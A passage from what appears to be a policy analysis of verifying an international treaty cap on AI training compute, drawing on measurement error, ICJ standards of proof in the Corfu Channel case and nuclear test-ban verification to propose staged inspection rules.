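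How close a developer can safely get to the cap depends on how accurately it measures its own compute. If it knows its total only to within a factor of 1.3, it has to stop at about 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP to keep the risk of a breach at 5%. If its measurement is accurate to 2% at 95% confidence, it can continue to 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP at the same risk. Accurate measurement therefore reduces the operating margin from about 20% of the cap to less than 2%. A developer that can measure this accurately and still exceeds the cap has usually either chosen to or failed to monitor its total.

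Some developers would still exceed the cap by accident, for instance if a design flaw made every meter of one type read too low, or if a company fine-tuned another company's finished model without knowing how much compute had gone into training it. The best provision for these cases is probably a duty to report the excess promptly and correct it, with no finding of violation if the developer kept a reasonable margin. The parties handled Iran's surplus heavy water in much the same way, although they had to improvise.

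A yearly allowance of excused breaches, like the test ban's, would work badly. Suppose a country has 20 developers that each train one model a year close to the cap and accept a 5% risk of going over. They would average one breach a year and have more than two in about one year in 13. If the treaty excused two breaches per country, the government would have to decide whose breaches to excuse, and could promise the exemptions in advance to two favoured companies. If it excused two per developer, the country could have 40 excused breaches a year. An allowance would also treat all breaches alike, although a run 3% over the cap is harmless compared with one at twice the cap.

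A compute treaty should define a "slight" excess with a number, which can be small. The argument for leaving the term undefined in nuclear testing was that testers had a reason to stay well below the limit if they did not know how much the other side would forgive. A developer with an accurate meter does not need that incentive, because it can aim below the cap. Leaving the term undefined would mostly give governments room to excuse their friends. If meters are accurate to 2%, the treaty could reserve the report-and-correct procedure for excesses of up to about 5% and treat anything larger as a serious matter. The 5% is an illustration, and negotiators would need evidence about real meters before choosing a figure.

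### Standards of proof between states

Treaties seldom specify how strong the evidence of a breach must be, and international courts have not set a consistent standard. *Taking and Assessing Evidence in International Adjudication* notes that courts and tribunals do not feel obliged to explain which standard they have applied. *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice* finds the standards in international law "extremely unclear", and describes a judgment in which the court contradicted a standard it used elsewhere in the same decision.

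In a thesis on proof before the International Court of Justice (ICJ), Bills associates the terms "conclusive" and "fully conclusive" with grave allegations, and a more flexible approach with other cases. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) suggests that such phrases may be new names for familiar standards, which range up to proof beyond reasonable doubt. Either way, a government that accuses another of deliberately breaking a compute cap would probably need strong evidence.

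The most useful precedent is the Corfu Channel case. In October 1946 two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters, and Britain could not prove who had laid them. The International Court of Justice (1949) rejected the claim that Albania had arranged the minelaying with Yugoslavia, because so grave a charge required more certainty than the evidence gave. It then considered whether Albania had at least known about the mines, and set out four principles:

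1. A state may have to explain an unlawful act that took place on its territory, and cannot avoid this by saying that it knows nothing.
2. Control of the territory does not by itself prove that the state knew, and does not shift the burden of proof.
3. Because that control often keeps the victim from direct evidence, the victim may rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence.
4. The inferences must leave no room for reasonable doubt.

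The court inferred that Albania must have known about the minelaying from facts that supported one another. Albania had watched the channel closely enough to fire on passing ships. Laying the mines would have taken at least two hours, within about 500 metres of the coast and in sight of lookout posts. After the explosions, Albania did not protest about the mines or open an inquiry, whereas Greece appointed a commission at once.

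A government that suspects a secret training run is in a position similar to Britain's, since the chips and logs are on another state's territory. By the court's reasoning, it could ask for an explanation on modest evidence but would need much better evidence for a finding against the other state. It could combine a compute estimate with other facts, such as chip purchases, power use or testimony from staff. Applying the case to compute is an inference, and treaty partners could agree on different rules.

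A 5% rate of false accusation is too high to meet the fourth principle. Suppose that of 100 runs near the cap, 90 are exactly at it and 10 are at twice the cap. Outside estimates with a decision limit of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP would produce about eight accusations, of which fewer than half would be right. With records and a limit of 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, about three accusations in ten would still be wrong. If inspectors with records raised the limit to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, they would falsely accuse only one in a thousand runs at the cap. They would still catch 98% of the runs at twice the cap, and 99% of their accusations would be right. At the same rate of false accusation, outside estimates would catch only 3% of the runs at twice the cap.

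### A staged burden

Outside estimates are too weak for a finding, but they are good enough to justify questions. A treaty could therefore use them to start an investigation and require better evidence to finish it:

1. An outside estimate above a published trigger entitles other governments to ask about a particular run.
2. The state where the run took place must supply records or admit inspectors, and only that evidence can support a finding that the run exceeded the cap.
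3. If the state refuses, the other parties may count the refusal as evidence against it.

Each step has a precedent. The salbutamol rule also follows a measurement with a request for an explanation, and the Corfu judgment allows both demanding an explanation and drawing inferences. In 1990 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence could rule out major Soviet nuclear testing violations but could not tell slight ones from full compliance, and it considered that doubt sufficient reason to negotiate stricter verification. The full sequence for compute is an inference from these cases.

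The table compares it with a rule based on outside estimates alone. The comparison assumes that the state cooperates, that the records have a factor of uncertainty of 1.3 and a decision limit of 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, and that the two measurements have independent errors.

| Rule | Run at the cap questioned | Run at the cap wrongly found in violation | Run at twice the cap found in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
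| Outside estimate alone, finding above 2.5 × 10^25 | no separate stage | 5% | 34% |
| Questions above 10^25, then records | 50% | 2.5% | 89% |
| Questions above 3.3 × 10^24, then records | 97% | 5% | 99.9% |

The last row follows the 1990 test-ban protocol, which set its triggers for on-site checks at a third of the limit or less. The Senate committee explained that a violator trying to muffle a large explosion would have to make it look like 35 kt to avoid inspectors, which is much harder than making it look like 150 kt. Likewise, a developer with a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have to make it look smaller than 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to avoid inspection.

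A low trigger also flags developers whose training runs are far below the cap. A run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the permitted size, would have an 18% chance of prompting questions. That is tolerable if the developer only has to submit a short confidential report, but excessive if it has to host a team of inspectors for weeks. The treaty could require the report first and allow inspections only if the report did not settle the question.

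Critics could object that the second step reverses the burden of proof, whatever the treaty calls it. The editorial comment *Corfu Channel Case* made this criticism of the 1949 judgment, arguing that the freer use of inference in practice shifted the burden to Albania. The criticism is fair, so the demand should be kept narrow. A developer can show how many operations went into one named model, or what a particular cluster did in March, but it cannot prove that it never trained another model anywhere else. A state that suspects an undeclared run should have to identify a site, a period or a set of chips before the other state has to answer.

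Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. The Senate committee warned that Soviet intelligence could exploit nuclear inspections, and it considered it essential that the United States have the right to escort visitors, search their baggage and limit what their equipment could record. Training logs can reveal how a company builds its models, so even a developer that complies with the cap may have good reason to withhold them from a rival government.

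A refusal to provide records is weaker evidence of a violation if honest developers often refuse too. Suppose an analyst thinks it 90% likely that a run stopped at the cap and 10% likely that it reached twice the cap. An outside estimate of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP raises the probability of a violation to about 28%. The state then refuses to provide records. If nine in ten violators would refuse but only two in ten honest developers would, the probability rises to 64%. If half of honest developers would refuse in order to protect their secrets, it rises only to 41%.

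Neither figure is close to proof beyond reasonable doubt, so a refusal should not automatically count as a finding that the run exceeded the cap. The treaty could instead make refusal a separate breach, with penalties such as a suspension of chip sales until inspectors gain access. It could also let a neutral team examine the logs at the developer's own site and report only whether the total was above the cap. Sealed meters on the chips would be better still, if engineers can make them reliable. Innocent developers would refuse less often if they had less to reveal, so a refusal would be stronger evidence that the run exceeded the cap.
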